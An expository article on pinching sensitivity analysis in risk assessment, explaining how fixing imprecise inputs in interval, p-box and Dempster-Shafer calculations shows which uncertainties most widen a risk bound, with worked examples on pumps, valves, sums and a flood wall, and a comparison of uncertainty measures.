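# Pinching sensitivity analysis: finding which uncertain inputs most widen a risk bound

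## Why a risk estimate comes out as a range

Pinching is a form of sensitivity analysis, the study of how the result of a calculation depends on its inputs. It applies when the analyst knows some inputs to a risk calculation only within bounds, so the calculated risk is also a range. The analyst replaces one imprecise input with a more precise one, recalculates, and records how much the range narrows, then restores that input and repeats the process with the next. The more precise input is hypothetical. Ferson and Tucker (2006), in *Sensitivity in Risk Analyses with Uncertain Numbers*, describe pinching as a thought experiment about what would happen if there were less uncertainty about a number. The analyst does this to find which inputs would narrow the risk estimate most if someone studied them further.

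### Two kinds of uncertainty

Risk analysts distinguish two kinds of uncertainty about a quantity. Aleatory uncertainty is natural variability. The strongest gust to hit a building differs from year to year, and a longer record describes that variation without removing it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. The two usually occur together. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) uses wind load as an example. Wind varies naturally, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from a limited historical record, so their description of the variability is also uncertain.

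A calculation in the same paper shows how a single figure can hide this. A structure fails when the load on it exceeds its resistance. Resistance and load are independent and normally distributed, resistance with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and load with mean 20 and standard deviation 4. The probability of failure is then about 0.0027. This calculation accounts for the variability of load and resistance but treats their means and standard deviations as exact. Suppose, to extend the example, that tests show only that the mean resistance is between 45 and 55. The same formula then gives failure probabilities from about 0.0006 to 0.010, and the evidence gives no reason to favour one value over another.

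### Intervals, probability boxes and Dempster-Shafer structures

The simplest way to express epistemic uncertainty is as an interval, which gives a lower and an upper limit but no information about which values between them are more likely. Analysts who know only the limits of a quantity often treat every value between them as equally likely, a convention that goes back to Laplace, but this adds an assumption. For example, a uniform distribution over [0.01, 0.05] for a failure probability implies a 25% chance that the probability exceeds 0.04, while the interval alone does not specify that chance.

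Two numbers are not enough to describe a quantity that also varies. Its cumulative distribution function F gives, for each value x, the probability that the quantity is no greater than x. When the analyst cannot draw that curve exactly, a probability box, or p-box, gives a lower and an upper curve, and the true curve is assumed to lie between them. Faes, Daub and colleagues, in *Engineering analysis with probability boxes*, write this condition as F_lower(x) ≤ F(x) ≤ F_upper(x) for every x. The curves' rise from 0 to 1 as x increases represents how the quantity varies, and a wider gap between them means the analyst knows less about that variation.

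Faes and colleagues distinguish two types of p-box. In a parametric p-box, the analyst knows the distribution's family, such as normal, and has intervals for its parameters. A distribution-free p-box admits any distribution that fits between its two bounding curves. Precise numbers, intervals and precise distributions are special cases of the distribution-free type. When the two curves coincide, the p-box is an ordinary distribution. For an interval, the upper curve jumps from 0 to 1 at the interval's lower limit, and the lower curve makes the same jump at its upper limit.

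A Dempster-Shafer structure describes much the same situation by attaching probability to intervals instead of single values. Suppose that inspection records place the life of a valve between 1 and 3 years with probability 0.5, between 2 and 5 years with probability 0.3, and between 4 and 6 years with probability 0.2. The intervals may overlap, but their probabilities must add up to 1. The chance that a valve lasts no more than 3 years is at least 0.5, because the interval from 1 to 3 lies wholly within that limit, and at most 0.8, because every valve in the interval from 2 to 5 might also fail by year 3. Repeating this calculation at every value gives two cumulative curves, which form a p-box. Software often converts one form into the other for computation.

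### How bounds pass through a calculation

Suppose a plant loses cooling only if its main pump and backup pump both fail. Engineers put the probability that the main pump fails in a given year in [0.01, 0.05], and the probability that the backup then fails in [0.1, 0.4]. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing both pumps is the product of these two probabilities. The smallest product is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 and the largest is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, so the risk lies in [0.001, 0.02].

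Only the end points matter here, because the product rises whenever either probability rises. *How hard can it be?* (2024), which analyses cyberattack campaigns as trees of smaller steps, relies on the same property to avoid searching through every combination of the steps' probabilities. Checking only the end points fails when a result rises and then falls. For example, if x can be anywhere in [0.2, 0.9], x(1 − x) is 0.16 at x = 0.2 and 0.09 at x = 0.9, but it peaks at 0.25 when x = 0.5.

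If an analyst instead assumed that both pumps' failure probabilities were uniformly distributed over their intervals, the joint failure probability would have only about a 6 percent chance of exceeding 0.015. The upper part of the range would then look unlikely, even though the engineers supplied only the same four limits.

Independence is also an assumption, and it narrows the result. It may not hold for the pumps, since one flood could disable both. If the analyst knows nothing about how the failures are related, the Fréchet inequalities bound the probability that both happen. For two events with separate probabilities a and b, that probability is at least max(0, a + b − 1) and at most min(a, b). For the pumps this gives [0, 0.05], with an upper limit two and a half times as high as before. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) warns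 that assuming independence without support leads to bounds that are too narrow.

A risk estimate also comes out as a range when a quantity varies and its distribution isn't known exactly. Ferson and Tucker's demonstrations include a p-box for a normal quantity with standard deviation 1 and a mean somewhere in [8, 9]. Its bounds are the cumulative curves of the normal distributions with means 8 and 9. If the mean is 8, the probability that the quantity exceeds 10 is 0.023, because the threshold is two standard deviations above the mean. If the mean is 9, the threshold is one standard deviation above it and the probability is 0.159. The probability of exceeding 10 therefore lies in the interval [0.023, 0.159]. Learning that the mean is exactly 8.5 would reduce this interval to a single probability, 0.067, but the quantity would still vary as before.

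Combining two p-boxes takes more arithmetic. Ferson and Tucker describe the usual procedure for independent quantities:

- Cut each p-box into a Dempster-Shafer structure, a list of intervals with their probabilities.
- Combine every interval in one list with every interval in the other, using the operation that the risk formula calls for.
- Multiply the probabilities of each pair, and rebuild a p-box from the resulting list.

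If the valve above has a 0.6 probability of going into service after a delay of 0 to 1 year, that delay can be added to the life interval of 1 to 3 years, which has probability 0.5. The result is an interval of 1 to 4 years with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Two lists of a hundred intervals each give ten thousand pairs, which a computer can process quickly. Calculating with intervals and p-boxes in this way is called probability bounds analysis. It gives the same results as the older methods of ordinary probability when distributions and dependences are precise, and interval arithmetic when only intervals are given.

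### What the bounds guarantee

The output bounds are certain to contain the true risk if the input bounds contain the true inputs and the formula and dependence assumptions are correct. Otherwise, the true risk may fall outside them. If the main pump's true failure probability is 0.08 and the backup's is 0.4, the probability that both fail is 0.032, well outside [0.001, 0.02], and the engineers could not detect the error from the arithmetic. In complicated formulas, especially those in which an uncertain quantity appears more than once, the bounds can also be wider than the evidence requires but still contain the true risk.

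Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection to bounds, calling the p-box a coarse approximation of epistemic uncertainty because it contains no information about what happens between its limits. One alternative is a hierarchical model, which places a probability distribution over the unknown parameters, so that some values of the mean resistance are treated as more likely than others. Faes and colleagues reply, in effect, that selecting one such distribution from those the interval allows can introduce knowledge that is not fully objective. Both points seem right, and which matters more depends on the evidence. Reducing a parameter to two limits loses information when the analyst has good data on it, but an analyst who has only the limits would have to invent a distribution between them. Ferson and Tucker concede that a p-box will often contain distributions that an expert would dismiss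 as far-fetched. They consider this tolerable in safety work, where the probability of extreme events matters more than the exact shape of the curve.

### Why the range does not identify its cause

Even a correct range reveals little about how to narrow it. The imprecision in the pumps' range of [0.001, 0.02] comes from both pumps' failure probabilities. But the range would be the same if engineers knew that the backup's failure probability was exactly 0.1 and knew only that the main pump's was between 0.01 and 0.2, in which case all the imprecision would come from the main pump.

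The input with the widest interval does not necessarily widen the risk bound the most. The backup's interval is 0.30 wide and the main pump's is only 0.04, but fixing the main pump narrows the risk slightly more. Fixing the main pump at 0.03 leaves a risk in [0.003, 0.012], while fixing the backup at 0.25 leaves [0.0025, 0.0125]. An input's effect depends on both its own imprecision and how the formula uses it, and here the formula multiplies the main pump's small interval by a comparatively large number.

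The sources of uncertainty are even harder to separate in a p-box. When an interval, which represents ignorance, is combined with a probability distribution, which represents variability, the result is a p-box that mixes the two. To find out what a particular input contributes, an analyst has to change that input and run the calculation again.

### Where the method came from

Scott Ferson and W. Troy Tucker worked at Applied Biomathematics, a research company in New York State. They and their colleague Janos Hajagos presented pinching at a conference in Santa Fe in March 2004, and their paper appeared the next year in the proceedings, *Sensitivity Analysis of Model Output*, edited by Hanson and Hemez (2005). Ferson and Tucker followed it with two fuller accounts in 2006. Their journal article, *Sensitivity analysis using probability bounding*, shows how to pinch inputs to precise distributions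 or to single values. Their report for Sandia National Laboratories, the American nuclear weapons laboratory that funded the work, also covers Dempster-Shafer structures and applies the method to the reliability of a dike.

Pinching resembles a method long used with Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for every input many times and collects the results. Analysts set one variable to its mean or another fixed value, run the simulation again, and compare the variance of the output with that of the original run. The Sandia report does not claim the basic idea as new and cites examples from 1987 onward, including work on fault trees (diagrams of how component failures combine into a system failure) and on the consequences of reactor accidents. In a more thorough version, called freezing, the analyst fixes the variable at many values in turn, according to their probabilities, and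 averages the effect.

Unlike this practice, pinching can remove ignorance about an input while keeping its variability. In the simulations Ferson and Tucker had in mind, each uncertain input is a single precise distribution, and fixing it at a point eliminates its variability. With a p-box, an analyst can instead replace the whole box with one precise distribution. Ferson and Tucker note that this step has no counterpart in Monte Carlo sensitivity studies. It matters for planning research because measuring the wind can reduce ignorance about it but not its variability.

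Bounding also removes some of the work the older method required. The direct analogue of freezing an input would be to try every precise distribution that fits inside its p-box and draw an envelope around the results. The original calculation has already produced that envelope as the baseline bound, which is the output range when every input keeps its full imprecision. Pinching an input to any value within its bounds must give a result inside this range.

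Ferson and Tucker argue that bounding is already a sensitivity analysis, even without pinching. Analysts commonly test a risk model by rerunning it under different assumptions about the shape of a distribution, its parameters or the correlation between two inputs. Testing every combination of ten inputs with three settings each takes 59,049 runs. A single bounding calculation covers all of those settings and everything between them, provided the input bounds include them. Ferson and Tucker acknowledge that many analysts would call this uncertainty analysis instead. Sometimes this calculation is enough to make a decision, such as when the whole range falls below the tolerance limit, the level of risk above which an activity is considered unacceptable. But it varies every input at once and returns a single range, so it doesn't rank the inputs. Analysts can rank them by pinching one at a time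 and comparing the results, usually by the percentage reduction in the output's uncertainty.

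## How an imprecise input is replaced by a more precise one

A pinching analysis takes one calculation to find the baseline bound and one more for each input. The procedure that Ferson and Tucker describe comes to seven steps:

1. Calculate the output with every input at its full imprecision. The result, T, is the baseline bound.
2. Replace one imprecise input with a more precise one, the pinch value.
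3. Recalculate the output, leaving all the other inputs as they were. The result is R.
4. Compute the percent reduction, 100 × (1 − unc(R) / unc(T)), where unc( ) stands for a measure of how uncertain a result is.
5. Restore the original input.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for each of the other imprecise inputs.
7. Rank the inputs by their percent reductions, from largest to smallest.

Ferson and Tucker mostly use breadth, the area between the two curves of a p-box, as the uncertainty measure unc( ), although other measures are possible. The breadth of an interval is its width. A precise distribution has zero breadth, however much the quantity varies, because its two curves coincide.

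For the two cooling pumps, the baseline risk range was 0.019 wide. Fixing the main pump's failure probability at 0.03 left a width of 0.009, a reduction of 100 × (1 − 0.009/0.019), or 53%. Fixing the backup's at 0.25 left a width of 0.010, a reduction of 47%. If the analyst had skipped step 5 and left the main pump at 0.03 while fixing the backup, the risk would have become a single number, 0.0075, and the backup would have appeared to cause all the remaining uncertainty.

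Because the pinch value is hypothetical, analysts often use the midpoint of an interval or their best estimate. A different choice can change the percentage reduction in uncertainty.

### Four kinds of replacement

Ferson and Tucker list four things that can replace an imprecise input: a single number, a precise distribution, an interval with zero variance, or an input that is still imprecise but less so. These replacements remove different kinds of uncertainty, so they suit different decisions.

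Replacing a p-box with one precise distribution removes the input's epistemic uncertainty but keeps its natural variability. Research cannot reduce that variability, so an analyst deciding what to study next would use this pinch for an input that varies naturally.

Replacing an input with a single number removes both kinds of uncertainty, but what this represents in practice depends on the input. In their study of a dike, Ferson and Tucker knew the thickness of the facing blocks only within an interval, and they replaced the interval with its midpoint. Because the thickness is fixed, a perfect measurement would yield a single number, so the pinch represents what research could achieve. Wave height varies, so replacing it with a single number would be counterfactual. Only an engineering intervention could hold a varying quantity constant, which is why Ferson and Tucker recommend this use of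 the pinch for planning remediation or designing a manufacturing process.

Pinching an input to an interval with zero variance removes its variability but keeps the uncertainty about its value. The pinched input is a constant whose value nobody knows exactly. An ordinary interval does not require the quantity to be constant. A quantity confined to [5, 6] might alternate between 5 and 6, which would give it a variance of 0.25. In general, the variance of a quantity confined to [a, b] can be anything from 0 to (b − a)²/4, and the zero-variance pinch adds the condition that it is 0. Ferson and Tucker use this pinch to explore what would follow if a quantity thought to vary turned out to be fixed. It could also represent a control device that holds a quantity steady at a level nobody has measured precisely.

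Most real research only narrows the bounds on an input. If a test programme reduced the interval for the main pump's failure probability from [0.01, 0.05] to [0.02, 0.04], the risk would lie in [0.002, 0.016]. This interval is 26% narrower than the original, half the reduction achieved by fixing the probability at 0.03. Ferson and Tucker treat the other three replacements as extreme cases of this partial narrowing.

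### When a quantity could be constant

The zero-variance pinch works only if the p-box has a core, the range of values where the upper curve has already reached 1 and the lower curve is still at 0. The cumulative curve of a constant jumps from 0 to 1 at the constant's value, and this jump fits between the two bounding curves only inside the core. The core of an interval is the whole interval.

The core of a Dempster-Shafer structure is the set of values that all its intervals share. The valves in the earlier example have lives between 1 and 3, 2 and 5, or 4 and 6 years. This structure has no core because the first and last intervals do not overlap. No single lifetime is consistent with all the records, so the valves' lives must vary.

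The last of Ferson and Tucker's eight small pinching studies, each on the sum of two quantities, demonstrates the zero-variance pinch. The first quantity has a minimum of 4, a maximum of 7 and a mean somewhere in [5, 6]. Its core is [5, 6], since a constant equals its own mean. The second quantity is independent of the first and has a triangular distribution with its minimum in [7, 9], mode in [8, 10] and maximum in [9, 12]. Replacing the first quantity with a constant somewhere in [5, 6] reduced the breadth of the sum by 32.3%.

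Removing variability reduces breadth, which measures ignorance, because much of the first quantity's breadth came from not knowing how it varies. With a mean of 5, for instance, its values might cluster around 5 or split between the extremes of 4 and 7. Pinching the quantity to a constant removes this uncertainty, and its own breadth falls from about 2.6 to 1. The pinch also lowers the largest possible variance of the sum from 3.42 to 1.2.

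A p-box can have a core even when the quantity cannot be constant. Suppose an analyst knows that a quantity is uniformly distributed over a range exactly 1 unit wide, which starts somewhere between 0 and 10. The bounding curves have a core from 1 to 10, but the quantity varies under every distribution the analyst considers possible. The p-box contains only the two curves, so the analyst has to go back to the evidence before pinching the quantity to a constant.

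### Pinching the parts of a sum

The other seven studies all use the same two quantities, A and B. A has a uniform distribution with its minimum in [4, 5] and its maximum in [5, 6]. B is the normal quantity from the earlier p-box example, with a variance of 1 and a mean in [8, 9]. Ferson and Tucker cut off its tails at 5.4 and 11.6. Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003), in *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, explain that two curves can enclose a class of distributions like A's. For A, the left curve is the uniform distribution from 4 to 5, and the right curve is the uniform distribution from 5 to 6. The baseline for A + B has an area of 2.12 if A and B are independent and 3.05 if the analyst assumes nothing about how they are related.

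The table below shows the reductions that Ferson and Tucker report, followed by the reductions for the same inputs when the areas are calculated exactly.

| Study | Dependence in the baseline | Replaced | Pinch value | Reported reduction | Exact reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent | A | Uniform from 4.5 to 5.5 | 47.1% | 50% |
| 2 | Independent | B | Normal, mean 8.5, variance 1 | 47.2% | 50% |
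| 3 | Unknown | A | Uniform from 4.5 to 5.5 | 32.8% | 33.3% |
| 4 | Unknown | B | Normal, mean 8.5, variance 1 | 32.8% | 33.3% |
| 5 | Unknown | Dependence | Independence | 30.5% | 33.3% |
| 6 | Independent | A | A single number | 50.4% | 50% |
| 7 | Independent | B | A single number | 52.4% | 50% |

In study 1 the area fell from 2.12 to about 1.12. Study 2 gave almost the same result, even though B has a variance of 1 and the distribution replacing A has a variance of only 0.083. Breadth does not reflect this variation, because the area between two cumulative curves that do not cross equals the difference between their means, and that difference is one unit for both A and B.

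The left curve of A + B combines the lowest distributions of A and B, which have means of 4.5 and 8, so its mean is 12.5. The right curve has a mean of 14.5. The exact baseline area between the curves under independence is therefore 2, and removing the ignorance about either input reduces it to 1.

The excess in the published areas very probably comes from the way the software cuts curves into slices. Ferson and colleagues use 100 slices of equal probability as standard and describe algorithms that round outwards, so that the bounds contain any error from the slicing. This rounding increases A's area from 1 to 1.01 and B's to about 1.05, which match the areas left in studies 7 and 6, where only one imprecise input remained. The differences between 47%, 50% and 52% thus reflect the rounding, and the gap between 52.4% for B and 50.4% for A is not a reason to rank B higher.

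Replacing B with a distribution and replacing it with a number have exactly the same effect on breadth, but they lead to different conclusions about risk. Suppose harm occurs when A + B exceeds 15. If the tails of B are not truncated, the baseline probability of harm is between about 0.01 and 0.32. If B is normal with a mean of 8.5, this range narrows to between 0.03 and 0.17. If B is fixed at 8.5, the sum cannot exceed 14.5, so the probability of harm is zero. An analyst who used the fixed number to plan research would conclude that better data on B might remove the danger, but only controlling B could do that.

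### Pinching the dependence between inputs

An analyst can also pinch by replacing ignorance about how two inputs are related with a specific assumption. In study 5, Ferson and Tucker left A and B as imprecise as before but assumed they were independent, instead of making no assumption about their dependence. The area fell from 3.05 to 2.12, a reduction of 30.5%. They class this as a partial narrowing because it makes the joint distribution of A and B more precise. They could have specified any other form of dependence.

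By exact calculation, learning the dependence narrows the bounds here as much as learning either distribution. When the dependence is unknown, the bounds on the sum are as wide as if A could take any value from 4 to 6 whatever the value of B. The bounding curves are then normal distributions with means of 12 and 15, and the area between them is 3. Pinching any one of A, B or the dependence reduces the area to 2. An analyst who pinched only A and B would therefore miss one of three equally important sources of uncertainty.

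For the pumps, the dependence matters more than either failure probability. With nothing known about how the failures are related, the risk lies in [0, 0.05]:

- Establishing that the failures are independent brings it to [0.001, 0.02], a reduction of 62%.
- Fixing the main pump's failure probability at 0.03, with the dependence still unknown, gives [0, 0.03], a reduction of 40%.
- Fixing the backup's at 0.25 changes nothing. Both pumps can fail no more often than the main pump does, and that limit is still 0.05.

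The backup accounted for a 47% reduction when the baseline assumed that the pumps fail independently. Engineers who assumed this without evidence might therefore pay to test the backup when they should first find out whether one flood could disable both pumps.

The baseline also affects the percentages when the pinched result stays the same, so percent reductions are comparable only when they share a baseline. Ferson and Tucker note that dependence makes no difference to a sum once one of its parts is a fixed number, so the areas left in studies 6 and 7 would be the same without the assumption of independence. But the reductions would be 65.5% and 66.9% instead of 50.4% and 52.4%, because they would be measured against the larger baseline of 3.05.

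### Why a pinch cannot widen the bound

The baseline for A + B is an envelope that encloses every distribution that results from adding a possible distribution of A to a possible distribution of B. Pinching A to something inside its bounds removes some of A's possible distributions and adds none, so every sum that is possible after the pinch was also possible before it.

At each value x, the upper curve of the envelope is the highest cumulative probability that any sum on the list gives, and the lower curve is the lowest. Taking sums off the list cannot raise the highest or reduce the lowest, so the gap between the curves stays the same or shrinks at every x, and so does the total area. The same argument holds for any formula, for several inputs pinched together, and for a change from unknown dependence to independence, since the baseline already includes independence. Percent reductions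 in breadth therefore lie between 0 and 100.

The guarantee applies only if the pinch value is something the input could have been. A single number fails this test when the input has no core. B must vary, so holding it at 8.5 describes a case outside the baseline, and the resulting probability of exceeding 15 is zero, outside the baseline range of 0.01 to 0.32. The area of A + B still shrank in study 7, but the area can grow with other formulas. For example, the product of an unknown factor in [0, 1] and a quantity that varies uniformly between 0 and 10 has a breadth of 5. Holding the varying quantity at 9 gives the interval [0, 9], with a breadth of 9, so the percent reduction is −80%. Holding a varying quantity at a high level changes the system, and the new system can be harder to predict.

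The argument also assumes exact bounds. When an uncertain quantity appears more than once in a formula, simple interval arithmetic lets each appearance take a different value, which Ferson and Tucker call the repeated variables problem. Consider x + z − x, with x and z both in [0, 1]. The two appearances of x cancel, so the true range is [0, 1] and comes entirely from z. Simple interval arithmetic gives [−1, 2]. Fixing x at 0.5 then appears to reduce the width by 67%, and fixing z at 0.5 by only 33%. Both pinched results lie inside the computed baseline, as they should, but x is wrongly ranked above z.

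Sampling error can put the pinched bounds partly outside the baseline bounds, even when the original input allows the pinch value. If the analyst estimates the bounds from a limited number of model runs, the baseline runs may miss an extreme that appears in the pinched runs, which can make the pinched result wider. A negative reduction in breadth for such a pinch value is therefore a sign of an error in the calculation.

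## How the narrowing is measured

Breadth is only one way to express the output's uncertainty as a single number. Ferson and Tucker think no measure is best for every purpose, since any single number leaves out much of what a p-box contains. The choice matters because two measures can rank the same inputs in opposite orders.

### Breadth and slices through the p-box

If F_upper and F_lower are the bounding curves of the output y, its breadth is

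breadth = ∫ (F_upper(y) − F_lower(y)) dy,

in the same units as y. For a Dempster-Shafer structure, this area equals the average width of the intervals, weighted by their probabilities. The valve lives in the earlier example have a breadth of 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.3 years.

Breadth does not distinguish a known constant from a quantity that varies widely but has a precise distribution. It also gives little weight to extremes, because it averages the horizontal gap between the curves over all probability levels, and the worst 0.1% of outcomes get only 0.1% of the weight.

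Risk analysts often want only the probability that the output crosses a threshold. At that threshold, the p-box's two curves give an interval [L, U] for this probability, with width U − L. Analysts can also fix a probability p and find the interval for the corresponding quantile, such as the water level that 99.9% of years stay below. This interval's width is Q_upper(p) − Q_lower(p), the quantile's highest possible value minus its lowest. Each width describes the p-box at only one threshold or probability, so a pinch that greatly narrows the bound there may narrow it little elsewhere.

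An analyst who only needs to know whether a risk stays below a tolerance limit can track the upper end alone. The percent reduction is then 100 × (1 − U_R/U_T), where U_T and U_R are the upper ends before and after the pinch. This measures the change in the worst case, but it can miss a change in uncertainty because it ignores the lower end. For example, the intervals [0.001, 0.02] and [0.019, 0.02] have the same upper end, although the second is far more precise.

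The log ratio, log(U/L), measures how large the upper end is relative to the lower. It suits risks that analysts know only to within a few powers of ten, because the ordinary width of such a range depends almost entirely on the upper end. But the log ratio doesn't reflect how large the risk is. A risk between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a million has the same log ratio as a risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10.

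### An example in which the measures disagree

Suppose the highest water level in a year follows a normal distribution, with a mean between 10 and 11 metres and a standard deviation between 1 and 2 metres. A flood wall reaches 16 metres. The probability that the water overtops the wall in a given year is then between about 1 in a billion and 0.0062. The table shows the percent reductions from fixing the mean at 10.5 metres or the standard deviation at 1.5 metres.

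| Measure | Value before pinching | Reduction from fixing the mean | Reduction from fixing the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 1.80 m | 56% | 44% |
| Width at the median | 1 m | 100% | 0% |
| Width at the 99.9th percentile | 4.09 m | 24% | 76% |
| Width of the overtopping probability | 0.0062 | 52% | 94% |
| Upper end of the overtopping probability | 0.0062 | 52% | 93% |
| Log ratio (base 10) of the overtopping probability | 6.8 | 24% | 83% |

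The mean is the more important input when measured by breadth, but the standard deviation ranks first on every measure that concerns floods, because uncertainty about it has more effect farther from the middle of the distribution. An analyst who ranked inputs by breadth would recommend studying the mean, even though a better estimate of the standard deviation would narrow the bounds on flood risk much more.

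### Why the log ratio suits products

Many risk formulas, including the one in the cooling-pump example, multiply an input by a function of the other inputs. For these formulas, pinching that input reduces the log ratio by the same amount whatever the pinch value. Let the output be y = x·g, where x lies in [a, b] and g, a function of the other inputs, ranges over [c, d]. Suppose a and c are positive and the value of x does not restrict the value of g.

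The baseline bound is [ac, bd], and its log ratio is log(bd/ac) = log(b/a) + log(d/c). Fixing x at any value x₀ in [a, b] gives [x₀c, x₀d]. Since x₀ cancels in the ratio of the two ends, the log ratio becomes log(d/c). The proportional reduction is therefore

log(b/a) / (log(b/a) + log(d/c)),

which does not contain x₀. The width, by contrast, falls from bd − ac to x₀(d − c), a proportional reduction of

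1 − x₀(d − c)/(bd − ac),

which gets smaller as x₀ rises.

The main pump's failure probability is in [0.01, 0.05] and the backup's is in [0.1, 0.4]. Fixing the main pump at 0.01 reduces the width of the risk range by 84%, while fixing it at 0.05 reduces it by only 21%. In both cases the ratio of the upper end to the lower falls from 20 to 4, which reduces the log ratio by 54%. Fixing the backup at any value reduces the log ratio by 46%, so the main pump always ranks slightly higher by this measure. The two reductions sum to 100% because the log ratio of a product is the sum of the log ratios of its factors.

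This result does not hold if x also appears inside g, or if the formula adds another uncertain term to the product. The log ratio also requires a lower end above zero, which many risk bounds lack. For example, the log ratio is infinite for Ferson and Tucker's bound of [0, 0.044] on the probability that their dike fails. It is also infinite for the pumps' risk, which lies in [0, 0.05] if nothing is known about how the failures are related.

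Replacing the zero with a small positive number makes the percentage depend on that number. Establishing that the pumps are independent gives a risk range of [0.001, 0.02]. This reduces the log ratio by 72% if the analyst replaced the original lower end with one in a million, and by 83% if the analyst used one in a billion.

### Nonspecificity and the Bhattacharyya distance

Nonspecificity measures how many possibilities the evidence leaves open. For a list of n alternatives, the Hartley measure of nonspecificity is log₂ n. For an interval of width w, the usual Hartley-like measure is log₂(1 + w). For a Dempster-Shafer structure, it is the average of the intervals' values, weighted by their probabilities. The valve lives have a nonspecificity of 0.7 × log₂ 3 + 0.3 × log₂ 4 = 1.71.

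In *Reduction of uncertainty using sensitivity analysis methods for infinite random sets*, Alvarez (2009) generalised pinching with a Hartley-like measure to find the best way to spend resources on narrowing the interval between an event's lower and upper probabilities. His method does not require the output's p-box, and he reports that it is several orders of magnitude more efficient than Ferson and Tucker's. Breadth is also an average over a list of intervals, so an analyst could compute it without drawing the p-box.

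Because the formula adds 1 to the width, nonspecificity depends on the units. Narrowing an interval from 2 years to 1 reduces its nonspecificity by 37%, but the same change measured in months, from 24 to 12, reduces it by 20%. Like breadth, nonspecificity summarises the whole output, so the pinch that reduces it most may not be the one that most narrows the bounds on the probability of a particular event.

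Bi, Broggi and colleagues, in *The Bhattacharyya distance*, measure instead how far apart the two sides of the output p-box are. They draw a random probability level for each input, find the interval of input values at that level, and search for the smallest and largest outputs those intervals allow. Repeating this many times produces one set of minimum outputs and one set of maximum outputs. They sort both sets into the same bins. If p_k is the fraction of minimum outputs in bin k and q_k is the fraction of maximum outputs, the distance is

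D = −log Σ √(p_k q_k).

The distance is zero when the two sets fill the bins in the same proportions. Bi and colleagues chose it because it gives one number even for a model with several outputs, and because it avoids estimating the cumulative curves, which takes a lot of computation for complex models.

This measure mixes ignorance with variability. If the two bounding curves are normal with the same standard deviation σ and means δ apart, the distance is δ²/(8σ²). For a normal quantity with a mean in [8, 9], the distance is 0.125 if the standard deviation is 1 and 12.5 if it is 0.1, although the mean is equally uncertain and the breadth is 1 in both cases. When the two sets of outputs share no bins, the distance is infinite however far apart they are. This happens whenever the output is an interval wider than a bin.

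Bi and colleagues build three indices on this distance:

- The proportional index is the percent reduction in the distance, averaged over many pinch values.
- The variance-based index is the standard deviation of the distances left after those pinches, divided by their mean.
- The comprehensive index is the product of the other two.

The comprehensive index can be zero for an important input, which would lead an analyst to conclude that the input does not matter. In the earlier sum A + B, pinching B to a normal distribution with any mean in [8, 9] reduces the Bhattacharyya distance by about 75%. Because the reduction is the same for every mean, the variance-based index is zero, and so is the comprehensive index.

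### Why the reductions need not sum to 100%

Ferson and Tucker multiply three inputs, each in [0, 2], so the product lies in [0, 8]. Fixing any one input at its midpoint, 1, narrows the product's range to [0, 4], a 50% reduction in width, so the three reductions sum to 150%. With ten such inputs, each pinch would still halve the width, and the reductions would sum to 500%. The product is large only when all the inputs are large, so pinching any one of them removes much of the same part of the range, and the sum counts that part repeatedly.

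The reductions can also sum to less than 100%. When the dependence between A and B is unknown, the reductions from pinching each of them total only 67%, and ignorance of the dependence accounts for the rest.

Ferson and Tucker also claim that the reductions fail to sum to 100% even for sums of independent quantities. Their evidence is the pair of reductions they report for A and B, which fall short of 50% each only because of the software's rounding. When independent quantities are added, their breadths add too, because the average width of the combined intervals is the sum of their separate average widths. A calculation in Hübler's *Consistent Sensitivity Indices for p-Boxes* (2023) agrees. He took y = x₁² + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ have the same p-boxes as A and B. The breadth of x₁² is 10 and the breadth of x₂ is 1, and he reports shares of 0.91 and 0.09.

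Whether the reductions sum to 100% therefore depends on both the formula and the measure. If the three multiplied inputs each ranged over [0.5, 2], fixing one at 1 would reduce the width of the product by 52% but its log ratio by exactly a third.

Ferson and Tucker use the product example to dispute Andres's 2003 claim that a model can have at most ten influential inputs, where an influential input contributes at least 10% of the uncertainty. Andres compared the inputs to members of Canada's House of Commons, few of whom can be influential. His limit follows only if the contributions sum to 100%. Ferson and Tucker instead compare inputs to United States senators, any of whom can block a bill by filibuster unless three-fifths of the senators vote to end debate. If a senator's importance is the ability to stop legislation, all hundred could be important. Ferson and Tucker agree that a few inputs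 often dominate in practice, but they say an analyst cannot assume this.

### The case against variance

Andres's claim relies on variance being divisible into parts that sum to the whole. Ferson and Tucker call the belief that other measures of uncertainty share this property "the anova myth", after the analysis of variance. They object on several grounds to treating variance as the natural measure of uncertainty.

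Variance can fail to reflect ignorance at all. Every distribution the analyst considers possible for B has a variance of 1, so pinching B to one of them leaves its variance unchanged, even though the pinch removes all ignorance about B and half the breadth of A + B. Entropy, a measure of randomness that some researchers prefer, has the same problem because it is 2.047 bits for every possible distribution of B.

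An input's variance also does not predict how much pinching it will narrow the bound. For example, pinching A narrows the bound on the sum as much as pinching B does, although B varies far more.

The variance of a p-box is often an interval. A could be uniform from 4 to 6, with a variance of 0.333, or constant at 5, with a variance of zero. Summarizing a p-box with one number, such as its largest possible variance, discards information. Maximum entropy, for example, is the same for an interval, for a uniform distribution over that interval, and for some p-boxes that lie between the two.

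Ferson and Tucker's most practical objection to variance is that it is often a poor guide to the probability of extreme outcomes, which is what risk analysts usually care about. The flood-wall example shows that breadth can be a poor guide to extremes too, so this objection is a reason to measure the probability of harm directly.

### What variance-based methods do better

When every input has a precise distribution, variance has advantages that pinching lacks. The first-order Sobol' index of an input X_i is

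S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y),

where E[Y | X_i] is the average output when X_i is known and the other inputs still vary. It equals the share of the output's variance that the analyst can expect to eliminate by learning X_i. It averages over all possible values of X_i according to their probabilities, so the analyst does not have to select a pinch value.

Sobol' indices also separate an input's own effect, measured by its first-order index, from its interactions with other inputs. For independent inputs, the first-order indices and all the interaction indices sum to 1 (Schöbi and Sudret, 2017, *Global sensitivity analysis in the context of imprecise probabilities (p-boxes)*). An input's total index is its first-order index plus the indices of all the interactions that involve it.

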